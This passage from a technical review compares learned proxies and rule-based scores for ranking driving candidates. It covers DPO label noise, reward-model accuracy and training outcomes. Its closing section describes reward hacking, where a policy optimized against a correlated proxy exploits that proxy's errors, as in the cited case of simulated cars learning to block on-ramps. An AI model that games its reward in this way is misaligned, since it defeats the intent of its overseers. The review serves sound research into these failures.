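| Learned, paired preferences only | 12.65% | 1.73 m |
| Learned, imitation only | 9.37% | 1.75 m |
| Learned, imitation and paired preferences | 8.04% | 1.91 m |
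| Learned, imitation and unpaired preferences | 12.12% | 1.56 m |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.33 m |

The last learned scorer, Ren and colleagues' own method, picks the candidate closest to the human path slightly less often than the version trained only on paired preferences, but its choices are closer to that path on average. Top-1 agreement and regret again favor different methods.

The rules pick the candidate closest to the human path less often than a random choice would. They come from NAVSIM, and a rule that rewards progress tends to favor plans that go further than the human driver. In Yao and colleagues' results, the best of 256 plans has a progress score of 97.1, compared with 87.5 for the human. Rao and colleagues found a path that outscored the human's in 55% of the scenes for which they kept alternatives. A plan that ends several meters from the human path may therefore be good driving,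 or even better than the human's by NAVSIM's standards.

The comparison below shows how much of the gap between random and ideal selection each approach recovers. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the units differ.

| | ADV-0 paper | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 32 paths for another vehicle | 133 plans for the ego |
| Oracle | Lowest return in the simulator | Smallest distance from the human path |
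| Rules | Simulator's reward, without the speed term | NAVSIM's driving rules |
| Training data for the learned estimator | About 11,000 returns per run | About 4 million frames |
| Gap recovered by rules | 85% | 27% |
| Gap recovered by learning | 78% | 66–74% |

The learned estimators do about equally well in the two studies, but the rules do far worse in the second, probably mainly because the studies use different oracles. ADV-0's proxy calculates nearly the same quantity that the simulator reports. In Ren and colleagues' study, three of the four learned scorers are trained directly to pick the candidate closest to the human path, which is what the test measures, while the rules don't take that path into account.

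The inputs also favor the proxy in ADV-0 and the learned scorers in Ren and colleagues' paper. ADV-0's proxy uses exact positions and a recent record of how this particular ego drives, while the learned model it is compared with has few training examples. Ren and colleagues' scorers have hundreds of times as many examples, along with camera and laser features that can show why a human driver would slow down or keep to one side.

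The candidate pools also matter. ADV-0's candidates differ mainly in whether and when the van gets in the ego's way, and checking two paths for overlap measures this directly. Ren and colleagues' test uses normal driving without human takeovers, and nearly half of it is lane keeping. Many of the candidates probably avoid collisions and stay on the road, so the safety rules can't separate them. They differ mostly in speed and lane position, and a network can learn human drivers' habits in both, which NAVSIM's rules don't describe.

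Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes. To find out, researchers could score the same candidates with both kinds of estimator and compare the rankings with simulator returns and with the human path.

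## How many wrong labels can preference training tolerate?

ADV-0's geometric proxy misorders about one pair in five (pairwise accuracy 0.80). Random errors mostly slow training, and more pairs can make up for them. But if the proxy makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of candidate appears, more pairs reinforce that mistake.

### The ordering condition

The ADV-0 paper acknowledges that the proxy could bias the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the generator. It argues that the direction stays right if the proxy preserves the order of true returns in expectation:

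$$J(a) < J(b) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(a)] < \mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(b)],$$

where $J$ is the true return and $\hat{J}$ the proxy's estimate. The paper doesn't specify what the average $\mathbb{E}$ covers, but the natural reading is the five stored drives. The ego acts partly at random, so another five drives would have given a somewhat different estimate. On this reading, the proxy may misorder a pair now and then, provided that its average estimates are in the right order.

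With one pair in five misordered, the condition probably fails for some pairs, and it definitely fails where the proxy gives tied scores. For example, candidates C, D and E from the street scene all score 48. Averaging over other drives doesn't break these ties unless some of those drives cross one of the candidates' paths.

Even a proxy that met the condition could produce mostly wrong labels, because the condition compares averages and DPO uses only the sign of the difference. Suppose the estimate for $a$ is 45 with 70% of the possible sets of stored drives and 5 with the other 30%, while the estimate for $b$ is always 38. The average for $a$ is 33, which is below 38, as the condition requires. But 70% of the labels wrongly mark $b$ as the more harmful candidate. For DPO, the more relevant requirement is that the proxy orders each pair correctly more often than not.

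### From correlation to error rate

Researchers often report a Spearman correlation $\rho$ without an error rate. If true and estimated returns follow a bivariate normal distribution, one can be calculated from the other:

$$r = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation.

The second formula has a geometric explanation. The estimator orders two candidates correctly if the difference between their estimates has the same sign as the difference between their true returns. These two differences also have correlation $r$, and they behave like the projections of a randomly oriented vector onto two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = r$. The projections have opposite signs for a share $\theta/\pi$ of all directions. For the geometric proxy, $r$ is 0.785 and $\theta$ is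 38 degrees, so the error rate is 38/180, or 21%.

The table applies the formulas to the correlations from ADV-0's comparison of estimators.

| Estimator | Spearman correlation | Predicted accuracy, all pairs | Reported accuracy, pairs over 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-only | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Experience retrieval | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Reward model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Geometric proxy | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

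The agreement between the measured and predicted accuracies is somewhat misleading. As with the proxy, the measured accuracies leave out the close pairs, so they should be well above the predictions. Since they only match, the estimators make more mistakes on clearly different candidates than the normal model implies.

To estimate how much the mistakes matter, we can weight each pair by the difference between its true returns. Under the model, misordered pairs then account for $(1-r)/2$ of the total weight, which is 11% for the proxy. With the standard deviation of about 7.5 points estimated earlier, misordered pairs are 4 points apart on average, and correctly ordered pairs are 10 points apart. A generator that learns from the misordered pairs would mostly choose slightly less harmful attacks. The real share is probably higher than 11%, given the extra mistakes on clearly different candidates.

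### How random errors affect the DPO loss

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the pair. Let $z = s(\text{better}) - s(\text{worse})$ be the generator's learned preference for the candidate that is truly better, where $s$ is again $\beta$ times the increase in log-probability since the start of training. The average DPO loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(z) - e\log\sigma(-z), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz} = \sigma(z) - (1-e).$$

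At the start of training $z = 0$, and the slope is $-(1-2e)/2$. With perfect labels it would be $-1/2$, so random errors multiply the slope by $1-2e$. For $e = 0.2$, this factor is 0.6. On average, one label in five is wrong and cancels one of the four correct labels, which leaves the net effect of three correct labels out of five.

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = 1-e$, or

$$z = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

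For $e = 0.2$ this limit is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With perfect labels there is no limit, and the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. Random errors therefore make the generator less confident, but it still prefers the better candidate if $e$ is below one half.

Training will probably stop long before $z$ reaches the limit of 1.39, so the weaker gradient matters more than the limit on confidence. ADV-0 sets $\beta$ to 0.05, so $z$ reaches the limit only when the odds of generating the better candidate instead of the worse one are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, times what they were in the reference model. *DriveDPO* sets $\beta$ to 0.1, which reduces the factor to $4^{10}$, or about a million.

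More pairs can make up for a weaker gradient. Over $n$ independent pairs with label error rate $e$, the signal grows in proportion to $n(1-2e)$, while the noise grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio of error-free labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. Going by the reported accuracies, the factor is 2.8 for the geometric proxy, 3.7 for the reward model, 4.7 for retrieval and 6.9 for replay-only scoring. At an error rate of 40%, it would be 25.

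This favors the proxy, since its labels need no new simulation and tripling their number takes little compute. But pairs from the same scene aren't independent. They share five stored drives and often a candidate, so one badly overestimated return can reverse several labels at once. The 2.8 is therefore more of a lower limit.

### Errors that more data does not remove

An error rate of 20% could mean that every pair has a one-in-five chance of a wrong label, or that one kind of pair, making up a fifth of the total, is always mislabeled. For that kind of pair, $e = 1$ and the factor $1-2e$ is −1, so training pushes the generator at full strength in the wrong direction. Collecting more data makes the generator more confident in the mistake.

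The geometric proxy makes both kinds of error. The buffer holds a partly random set of drives, and new drives keep replacing old ones, so some mistakes average out over training. But new drives don't remove the errors that arise because stored drives can't react to the candidate. If these errors keep making the proxy rank candidate B as more harmful than A, the generator learns to produce B's rolling cut-ins, which leave the ego with 18 more points than A does. Because one network learns from all scenes, correct labels from similar scenes may outweigh the mistake, unless the proxy makes the same mistake there too.

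The training loss doesn't show whether label errors are mostly random or consistent. ADV-0 reports that training with the proxy's labels gives a low and stable preference loss, similar to training with oracle labels, and counts this in the proxy's favor. But the loss measures how well the generator fits its labels, whether or not they are correct. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the average loss on new pairs starts at 0.69 and can't fall below 0.50. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the generator can learn them as easily as correct ones and the loss can approach zero, so a low loss is better evidence that labels are consistent than that they are correct.

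One could test for systematic errors directly by scoring the same candidates with many different sets of stored drives and comparing each ranking with the ranking from oracle rollouts. Pairs that the proxy misorders with nearly every set are systematic errors. The ADV-0 paper reports only overall accuracy, which does not separate these errors from those that vary with the set.

### Loss functions for noisy labels

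Preference data for language models also contains wrong labels, because people often disagree or make mistakes when they compare replies. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise levels of 20–40% in such data, so the proxy's 20% is at the low end of that range.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyze two ways of correcting the loss for an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss with the label reversed. The conservative loss, proposed by Mitchell in 2023, is a weighted average of the two:

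$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w).$$

This amounts to treating each label as only probably right, which keeps the generator from becoming too confident. Chowdhury and colleagues' own robust loss subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

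If labels are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the reversed terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that perfect labels would have given. The next table shows the strength of the push at the start of training for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Loss | Push from a single label | Average push with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Conservative | 0.30 | 0.18 |
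| Robust | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The robust loss restores the average push of 0.50 that ordinary DPO has with perfect labels. It does this by strengthening every push, including those from wrong labels, so it removes the bias but not the scatter. Chowdhury and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with perfect labels, the same factor as in the simple argument above.

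They tested the losses by training a small language model to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true scores. They trained on 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88, compared with 0.99 when it trained on perfect labels. With the reversed labels, the robust loss also reached 0.99, and the conservative loss reached 0.83. Ordinary DPO was also less stable, dropping to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering.

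ADV-0 would probably gain less from the robust loss. At the start of training, the gradients of the three losses differ only by a constant factor, which makes little difference because ADV-0's optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients. The losses diverge as $z$ moves away from zero, but $z$ probably stays small with a $\beta$ of 0.05.

Protection against noise can also lower scores when there is little noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests DPO-PRO, a cautious variant of DPO, on a public health task in which a language model turns health workers' priorities into reward functions. At a noise setting of 0.6, ordinary DPO scored 400, and three versions of DPO-PRO with different tuning scored between 447 and 500. At 0.3, ordinary DPO scored 729, and the three versions scored between 656 and 713.

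In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that a model trained with an ordinary loss, without a correction for noise, can order nearly all new pairs correctly even when almost half the labels are wrong. This requires enough training pairs, and preferred and rejected cases that are easy to tell apart. The gap between the tolerable error rate and one half shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ pairs. When the cases are harder to separate, the number of pairs required rises sharply, which may help explain why results differ so much between tasks. *ROPO* cites a case in which 10% more noise lowered DPO's win rate by 30%.

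Im and Li also consider labels that are more likely to be wrong when the two options are nearly equal, which is closer to how the proxy behaves, and reach much the same result. But their proof assumes that prompts fall into two clusters, with one answer always preferred in the first and the other in the second. Driving candidates don't fit this assumption, because candidate B beats C but loses to A, and the order can change as the ego improves.

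Two recent methods try to judge each label individually. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair, so that unreliable pairs count for less. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses how strongly the model being trained already prefers one option over the other to estimate whether a label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralizes the pair. Its approach could work well for scattered mistakes that contradict what the model has learned from other pairs. It would probably miss a systematic error, because once the model has learned the error, its preferences will match the wrong labels.

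Driving researchers can measure the error rate in a simulator, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known and in practice tune it by cross-validation. Running both candidates in 400 randomly chosen training pairs takes 800 rollouts, less than a sixth of what oracle labels for one adversary update would require. That would estimate an error rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points, though the ego's randomness would add some noise to the oracle's order. The same rollouts could also show which kinds of pairs are usually mislabeled, which would help with systematic errors.

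### Discarding doubtful pairs

ADV-0 uses the ordinary DPO loss and removes doubtful pairs beforehand. It keeps a pair only if the estimated returns are more than 5 points apart and the paths are more than 2 meters apart.

The distance rule is useful because the proxy can give two nearly identical paths for the van very different estimates if one touches the ego's stored path and the other misses it by a few centimeters. The real ego will deviate from its stored path by more than that, so the label is close to arbitrary. Such a pair also teaches the generator little, because raising the probability of one path tends to raise the other's too.

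ADV-0 does not specify exactly how it measures the distance between two trajectories, so it is unclear how strict the rule is. Its formula takes the norm of their difference. If that norm covers all 90 time steps together, paths that are 21 centimeters apart throughout would already reach the 2-meter threshold. Relaxing the threshold from 2 meters to 1 meter increased usable pairs per scene from 4.3 to 5.0 and lowered the trained ego's average return from 46.1 to 45.7, a drop small enough to be chance.

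The margin in estimated return has a larger effect. In the table below, the first, second and last columns come from the ADV-0 paper, and the other two are estimates from the normal model. "Equivalent perfect labels" is the number of pairs multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$.

| Margin | Pairs left per scene | Estimated share of wrong labels | Equivalent perfect labels | Trained ego's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
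| 0 | 7.6 | 21% | 2.5 | 44.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 9% | 2.7 | 46.1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4% | 2.1 | 45.6 |

Widening the margin leaves fewer labels, but a larger share of them are correct. By the model's estimate, raising the margin from 0 to 5 removes 3.6 pairs per scene, of which about 1.3 have wrong labels and 2.3 have correct ones. *PLC-DPO* objects to filtering because it discards usable information. Here the gain in accuracy slightly outweighs the loss of correct labels, and the ego trained with a margin of 5 also drives best. Raising the margin from 5 to 8 removes many correct labels but few wrong ones.

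The model predicts that a margin of 8 does worse than no margin, but in the driving results it does better. One possible reason is that the model counts all correct labels equally. A correct label on two candidates 1 point apart teaches the generator almost nothing about causing harm, so losing it matters little.

The paper gives no error bars for this test. The return of 46.1 matches the paper's average over six reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained five times, and the standard deviation between runs is typically 1.3 points. If every row in the table averages 30 runs, the difference between margins of 0 and 5 is about 3.5 standard errors and probably real. The difference between 5 and 8 is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance.

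A margin can't remove a wrong label when the estimated gap is larger than the margin. In the street scene, estimator P scored B 8 points below A, so that pair passes a margin of 5 with the wrong label. The estimated gap can be much larger when the proxy predicts a crash that the real ego would avoid.

ADV-0 could also largely avoid trading label quantity for accuracy by drawing more pairs per scene. It apparently draws only eight before filtering, and drawing more would take almost no extra compute because the proxy has already scored every candidate. With 20 draws and a margin of 8, about six pairs would remain, which is more than ADV-0 now keeps, and the estimated error rate would fall by roughly half.

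## Does a more accurate ranking produce better driving?

ADV-0 uses preference labels to train the generator, and the ego then trains against the generator's attacks. Better labels should lead to more harmful attacks, but they improve the ego's driving only if the ego learns more from those attacks.

### Five sources of labels

The ADV-0 paper compares egos trained with labels from oracle rollouts and from four versions of the geometric proxy. The row for the full proxy matches the paper's main results, so the figures are probably averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms and five test conditions (recorded traffic and four kinds of attack). The tests use 100 scenes that the egos haven't trained on. The last column shows each source's gain in return over no preference training, as a share of the oracle's gain.

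| Source of labels | Spearman correlation | Ego's return | Crash rate | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 42.7 | 25.8% | 0% |
| Collisions only | 0.58 | 42.8 | 27.0% | 2% |
| Collisions and progress | 0.69 | 45.0 | 25.4% | 63% |
| Full proxy with 10% noise | 0.73 | 45.6 | 24.3% | 80% |
| Full proxy | 0.77 | 46.1 | 24.0% | 94% |
| Oracle rollouts | 1.00 | 46.3 | 23.7% | 100% |

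Driving improves with each increase in correlation, but by less each time. Between 0.58 and 0.69, each additional 0.1 of correlation adds 2.0 points of return. Between 0.69 and 0.77 it adds 1.4 points, and between 0.77 and 1.00 it adds 0.09. If the average rate between 0.58 and 0.77 had continued, egos trained with oracle labels would have reached a return of about 50.

The full proxy trails the oracle by 0.2 points of return and 0.3 percentage points in crash rate. These gaps are too small to measure reliably, because runs with different random seeds typically vary by 1.3 points and 2.4 percentage points. If each row averages 30 runs, the oracle's real advantage in return could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9 points. Even 0.9 points would be only about a quarter of the full proxy's gain from preference training. The full proxy's lead of 1.1 points over the version with collisions and progress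 is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

The gain from preference training with the full proxy is between 3.0 and 3.6 points in all five test conditions, so it isn't limited to ADV-0's own attacks. It varies much more between learning algorithms, from 1.0 points for PPO to 7.9 for PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that limits safety violations. PPO-Lag accounts for 40% of the average gain. The paper doesn't break down the comparison of label sources by algorithm, so the flattening may not apply to all six algorithms.

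### Why the gains might level off

One possible reason is that the proxy's training labels are more accurate than its correlation suggests. ADV-0 discards pairs with similar estimated returns, which by the earlier estimate reduces the share of wrong labels from about 21% to 9%. Oracle labels can correct only the remaining 9%.

Another possibility is that the ego gains little from attacks more harmful than those the proxy already finds. ADV-0 chooses the attack for each training episode partly at random, with probability

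$$P(c) \propto e^{-\hat{J}(c)/\tau},$$

where $\hat{J}(c)$ is the ego's estimated return against candidate $c$ and the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. As $\tau$ approaches zero, ADV-0 always picks the candidate with the lowest estimated return. The paper found that this produced a worse ego than $\tau = 0.1$, probably because overly aggressive attacks overwhelm the ego early in training. At $\tau = 5$, the attacks were too mild to expose its weaknesses consistently. If the most harmful attack isn't the most instructive one, a perfect ranking is less valuable.

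The temperatures are hard to interpret, however. If returns are measured in points, $\tau = 0.1$ would make a candidate 1 point behind the leader about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, so the choice would be far from random. The returns may be rescaled first, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

### Random errors and missing terms

The five label sources differ in both the number and the kind of errors they make. Collision-only labels consistently undervalue attacks that block the ego early, and adding more pairs can't correct this. A full proxy with enough random noise to lower its correlation to 0.58 might therefore train a better ego than collision-only labels would.

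Training with collision-only labels brought almost no improvement in return, despite their correlation of 0.58. The resulting egos crashed slightly more often than those without preference training (27.0% against 25.8%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Only one comparison in the table changes the amount of random error and nothing else. Adding noise to the full proxy lowers its correlation from 0.77 to 0.73 and the ego's return by 0.5 points. The paper doesn't define "10% noise", but random noise with a tenth of the variance of the estimates would lower the correlation by about this much. The 0.5-point loss is about 1.5 standard errors, so even this comparison is weak evidence that random errors matter.

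A better experiment would start with oracle returns and add random noise until the correlation falls to 0.77, 0.69 and 0.58. Researchers could then compare egos trained on these noisy returns with egos trained on the three noise-free proxies. If both groups drove equally well at each correlation level, correlation alone would be a reasonable guide to a proxy's value. If the egos trained on noisy returns drove better, the proxies' systematic errors would be the cause.

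### No driving results for retrieval or the reward model

The ADV-0 paper doesn't report how well an ego drives after training with labels from experience retrieval or the learned reward model. It tests how well these estimators rank candidates, but otherwise compares them with the proxy and the oracle only by the generator's training loss. That loss is low and stable with the proxy, much as it is with the oracle, and worse with the other two.

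A low loss shows only that the labels are easy to fit. The generator fits oracle labels well, though, so a higher loss with another estimator's labels suggests that they contain scattered errors. Retrieval labels probably contain many such errors, because each estimate relies on a single past episode.

If return depended only on correlation, the table would imply a return of about 45.3 for the reward model (correlation 0.71) and about 44.0 for retrieval (0.64). The reward model's actual return may differ because it is trained on complete returns, including the ego's reactions, so its errors are different from those of a proxy with missing terms. Its return could be higher than 45.3 if its errors are mostly random, or lower if it consistently scores certain attacks wrongly.

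### Labels from an outdated policy

The ADV-0 paper also tests whether the labels need to be refreshed. One version makes all its preference pairs with the initial policy, before the ego starts training. It trains the generator on these pairs with the same budget as ADV-0, then freezes the generator while the ego trains for 1 million steps. The comparison uses TD3, one of the six learning algorithms, with five seeds per method.

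| Training method | Route completed | Crash rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 67.2% | 34.4% | 42.7 |
| Attacks from the original generator | 69.0% | 31.4% | 44.4 |
| Generator trained on fixed pairs | 71.8% | 37.8% | 43.1 |
| Generator trained by imitation and preferences | 70.7% | 29.1% | 45.5 |
| ADV-0, with refreshed labels | 74.3% | 25.5% | 48.6 |

Egos trained with fixed pairs crash in 37.8% of episodes, compared with 25.5% for ADV-0. They even crash more often than egos that never faced an attack. Their return only partly reflects this, because they also complete more of the route.

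An unchanging generator can't be the whole explanation, because the original generator also stays the same throughout training. Egos trained against it crash in 31.4% of episodes, 6.4 percentage points less than in the fixed-pairs runs. Preference training on the initial policy's labels therefore seems to have made the generator less useful than leaving it alone. That conclusion is less certain than the difference from ADV-0, because TD3 results vary a lot between seeds. If the fixed-pairs runs vary as much as those with the original generator, the 6.4-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, while the 12.3-point gap from ADV-0 is about four.

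Outdated labels could be the cause. If the initial policy is untrained, it crashes or leaves the road largely through its own mistakes, so its returns are a poor guide to which attacks will be hard for a competent driver. But the fixed-pairs version differs from ADV-0 in other ways. The ego faces a fully trained attacker from its first episode, instead of one that trains alongside it. The pairs also come only from the original generator, so they can't correct flaws that the generator develops during training.

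An experiment could isolate the effect of outdated labels by continuing to update the generator on its latest candidates but scoring them with drives from an earlier version of the ego. The main results suggest that a moderate delay does little harm. Oracle labels, which come from rollouts of the current policy, improve the ego's return by only 0.2 points over ADV-0's labels, which come from stored drives that can span about 180,000 training steps.

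The method that combines imitation with preferences shows that good labels aren't enough. It ranks attacks by the current ego's returns, as ADV-0 does, but also rewards the generator for resembling recorded traffic, and it trains by policy gradient instead of DPO. Its egos score 3.1 points lower than ADV-0's. This gap is nearly as large as the 3.3-point difference between the collision-only and full proxies, although that difference is averaged over all six algorithms.

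### Training a planner on predicted scores

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train planners, with the PDMS predicted by DriveReward-1B, a learned reward model, as the reward. They compared the driving of these planners with that of planners trained on the PDMS computed by rules. Unlike in ADV-0, the planner trains directly on the scores, without preference pairs, and the scored trajectories are the ego's own.

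The closed-loop test uses Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator. Its driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The planner is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that was first trained by imitation.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward-1B | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
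| PDMS computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus the model's extra scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Training on predicted scores raises the driving score by 11.2 points, which is 76% of the 14.8-point gain from rule-based scores. For the success rate, the figure is 60%. The paper calls the two rewards comparable in its abstract, but says that "a performance gap persists" when it discusses these results. The second description is more accurate, because the planner trained on predicted scores successfully completes about a sixth fewer routes than the one trained on rule-based scores.

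On its own, this gap could be chance. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so the difference in success rate is about nine routes, or roughly one standard error, and Chen and colleagues report a single result for each reward. But their NAVSIM results point the same way:

| Planner | PDMS before | Trained on predicted PDMS | Trained on rule-based PDMS | Share of gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 56% |
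| 8 billion parameters | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 52% |

On the NAVSIM subscores, planners trained on the reward model's predictions stay on the road about as well as those trained on rule-based scores, and they do slightly better on collisions and time to collision. But they score lower on progress, at 76.6 against 80.3 for the smaller planner and 80.9 against 84.7 for the larger one. DriveReward-1B's average error on progress is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it probably can't reliably rank safe plans by how far they get.

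Even so, the model is much more useful for training than for choosing a plan. When it chose between four plans from another planner, it achieved only 7% of the possible gain in PDMS, compared with more than half in training. Training combines scores from many scenes, so random errors partly cancel, but when choosing a plan, a single bad score can determine which one the car follows. The planner in the selection test was also stronger to begin with, which may have made its plans harder to tell apart.

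For developers who can't compute PDMS by rules, the relevant comparison is with no reinforcement learning. The Bench2Drive result is impressive by that standard, because DriveReward-1B was trained on real recordings but scored trajectories in a simulator it hadn't been trained on.

Comfort got worse with more faithful PDMS labels, falling from 42.9 to 19.2 with predicted scores and to 14.8 with rule-based ones. PDMS includes comfort, but Chen and colleagues note that nearly all trajectories in their dataset get full marks for it, so the labels do little to favor smoother driving.

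Their last experiment added DriveReward-1B's scores for command following and legality to the rule-based PDMS, so the combined reward no longer matched PDMS exactly. In NAVSIM, planners trained on the combined reward had the same PDMS as those trained on PDMS alone in one case (83.3) and a higher PDMS in two others (88.4 instead of 87.9, and 89.9 instead of 89.3). These differences are small, but they raise the possibility that training on a reward that matches PDMS less closely can sometimes produce a better planner.

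### Reward-model accuracy in language models

Researchers have studied this question more extensively in language models than in driving. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports fairly favorable results for accuracy tests. Reward models that score higher on RewardBench, which tests how well they rank answers, tend to be better overall. But a higher score doesn't always mean a better language model after training, and how easily the reward model can be exploited matters more than its score.

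Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the standard of quality. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In the ADV-0 results, ranking the four proxies by correlation gave exactly the same order as ranking them by return. The relationship may be stronger there because the four proxies are variations on one formula, while the 13 reward models can differ in many ways.

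Shang, Strauss and colleagues explain how a wrong score can speed up learning. In a simplified model of policy-gradient training, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a planner stops behind a van 30% of the time, merges smoothly 1% of the time and otherwise does something worse. Let the rewards be 0.8, 1 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the growth rates are

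$$\text{stop: } 0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372, \qquad \text{merge: } 0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014.$$

The probability of stopping grows about 26 times as fast as the probability of merging, and the planner can keep stopping for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives stopping a −1 as well, the average reward falls to −0.98. The growth rate for stopping then becomes slightly negative and the rate for merging rises to 0.020, so the planner moves directly toward merging, the better option. The wrong score lowers the model's ranking accuracy but helps training. This result applies to policy-gradient methods and may not hold for the DPO loss in ADV-0.

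The closest parallel to ADV-0 is an experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing models with online DPO, in which the current model keeps producing new pairs and another model, the judge, labels them. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but they trained worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, a version of one judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a version from later in its training with 82.3%. Larger judges generally did train better writers, even when they were larger than the writer.

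Raychev and colleagues measured story quality with a larger judge. Like the judges that did better, it answers immediately, so it may share their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story by the writer trained with an immediate judge in only 42. Driving researchers can instead run the trained policy in the simulator and measure its return directly.

*R-Align* (2026) describes a more serious failure. Two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One produced steady improvement, while the other caused a collapse in general ability, coding and instruction following. The collapse was not visible in the training curves because the reward rose steadily in both runs.

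## Does the agreement last once training optimizes against the proxy?

A correlation describes only the candidates that researchers tested. Preference training then changes the candidates, because the generator learns to produce more of whatever the proxy scores well. Some candidates score well because they really harm the ego, and others because the proxy misjudges them. The labels don't distinguish between the two, so training encourages both.

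### High agreement overall, none at the top

Here are ten invented attacks, from most to least harmful, with the ego's true return and a proxy's estimate for each.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Estimate | 18 | 26 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 |

The proxy mixes up the four most harmful attacks but ranks the other six perfectly. Across all ten, its Spearman correlation is 0.94, and it orders 42 of the 45 pairs correctly. Among the four most harmful, the correlation is 0, and it orders three of the six pairs correctly, no better than chance. Once the generator has learned to avoid the six mild attacks, all new pairs come from the other four, so their labels are useless, even though neither the proxy nor the ego has changed.

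A milder version of this happens with any imperfect proxy. Under the normal model used earlier, ADV-0's geometric proxy has a Pearson correlation of 0.785 with the true return. If the generator produced only attacks that now score in the proxy's most harmful eighth, the correlation within that group would fall to about 0.48.

In these examples, the proxy only stops being useful, but it can do harm if the generator finds attacks that were rare in the original test. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 candidates, the van creeps across the ego's lane in full view. The proxy predicts a crash because the van's path crosses every stored drive, but the real ego only slows down a little. Attacks this rare barely affect the measured correlation, but the proxy would rank them higher in nearly every comparison, so training could make them common.

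### How a correlated proxy can backfire

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied this problem for reinforcement learning in general. They start from a base policy, which behaves reasonably before any optimization. They call a proxy reward correlated if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the base policy never reaches, and optimization often leads the policy into them.

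One experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues simulates a highway on which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human-driven traffic. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is mainly their average speed. The two rewards are clearly correlated when the autonomous cars drive much as people do. But when the researchers optimized the proxy, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

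The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The "penalty" is for departing from the base policy, and the next few paragraphs explain it.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
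| True reward | −0.93 |

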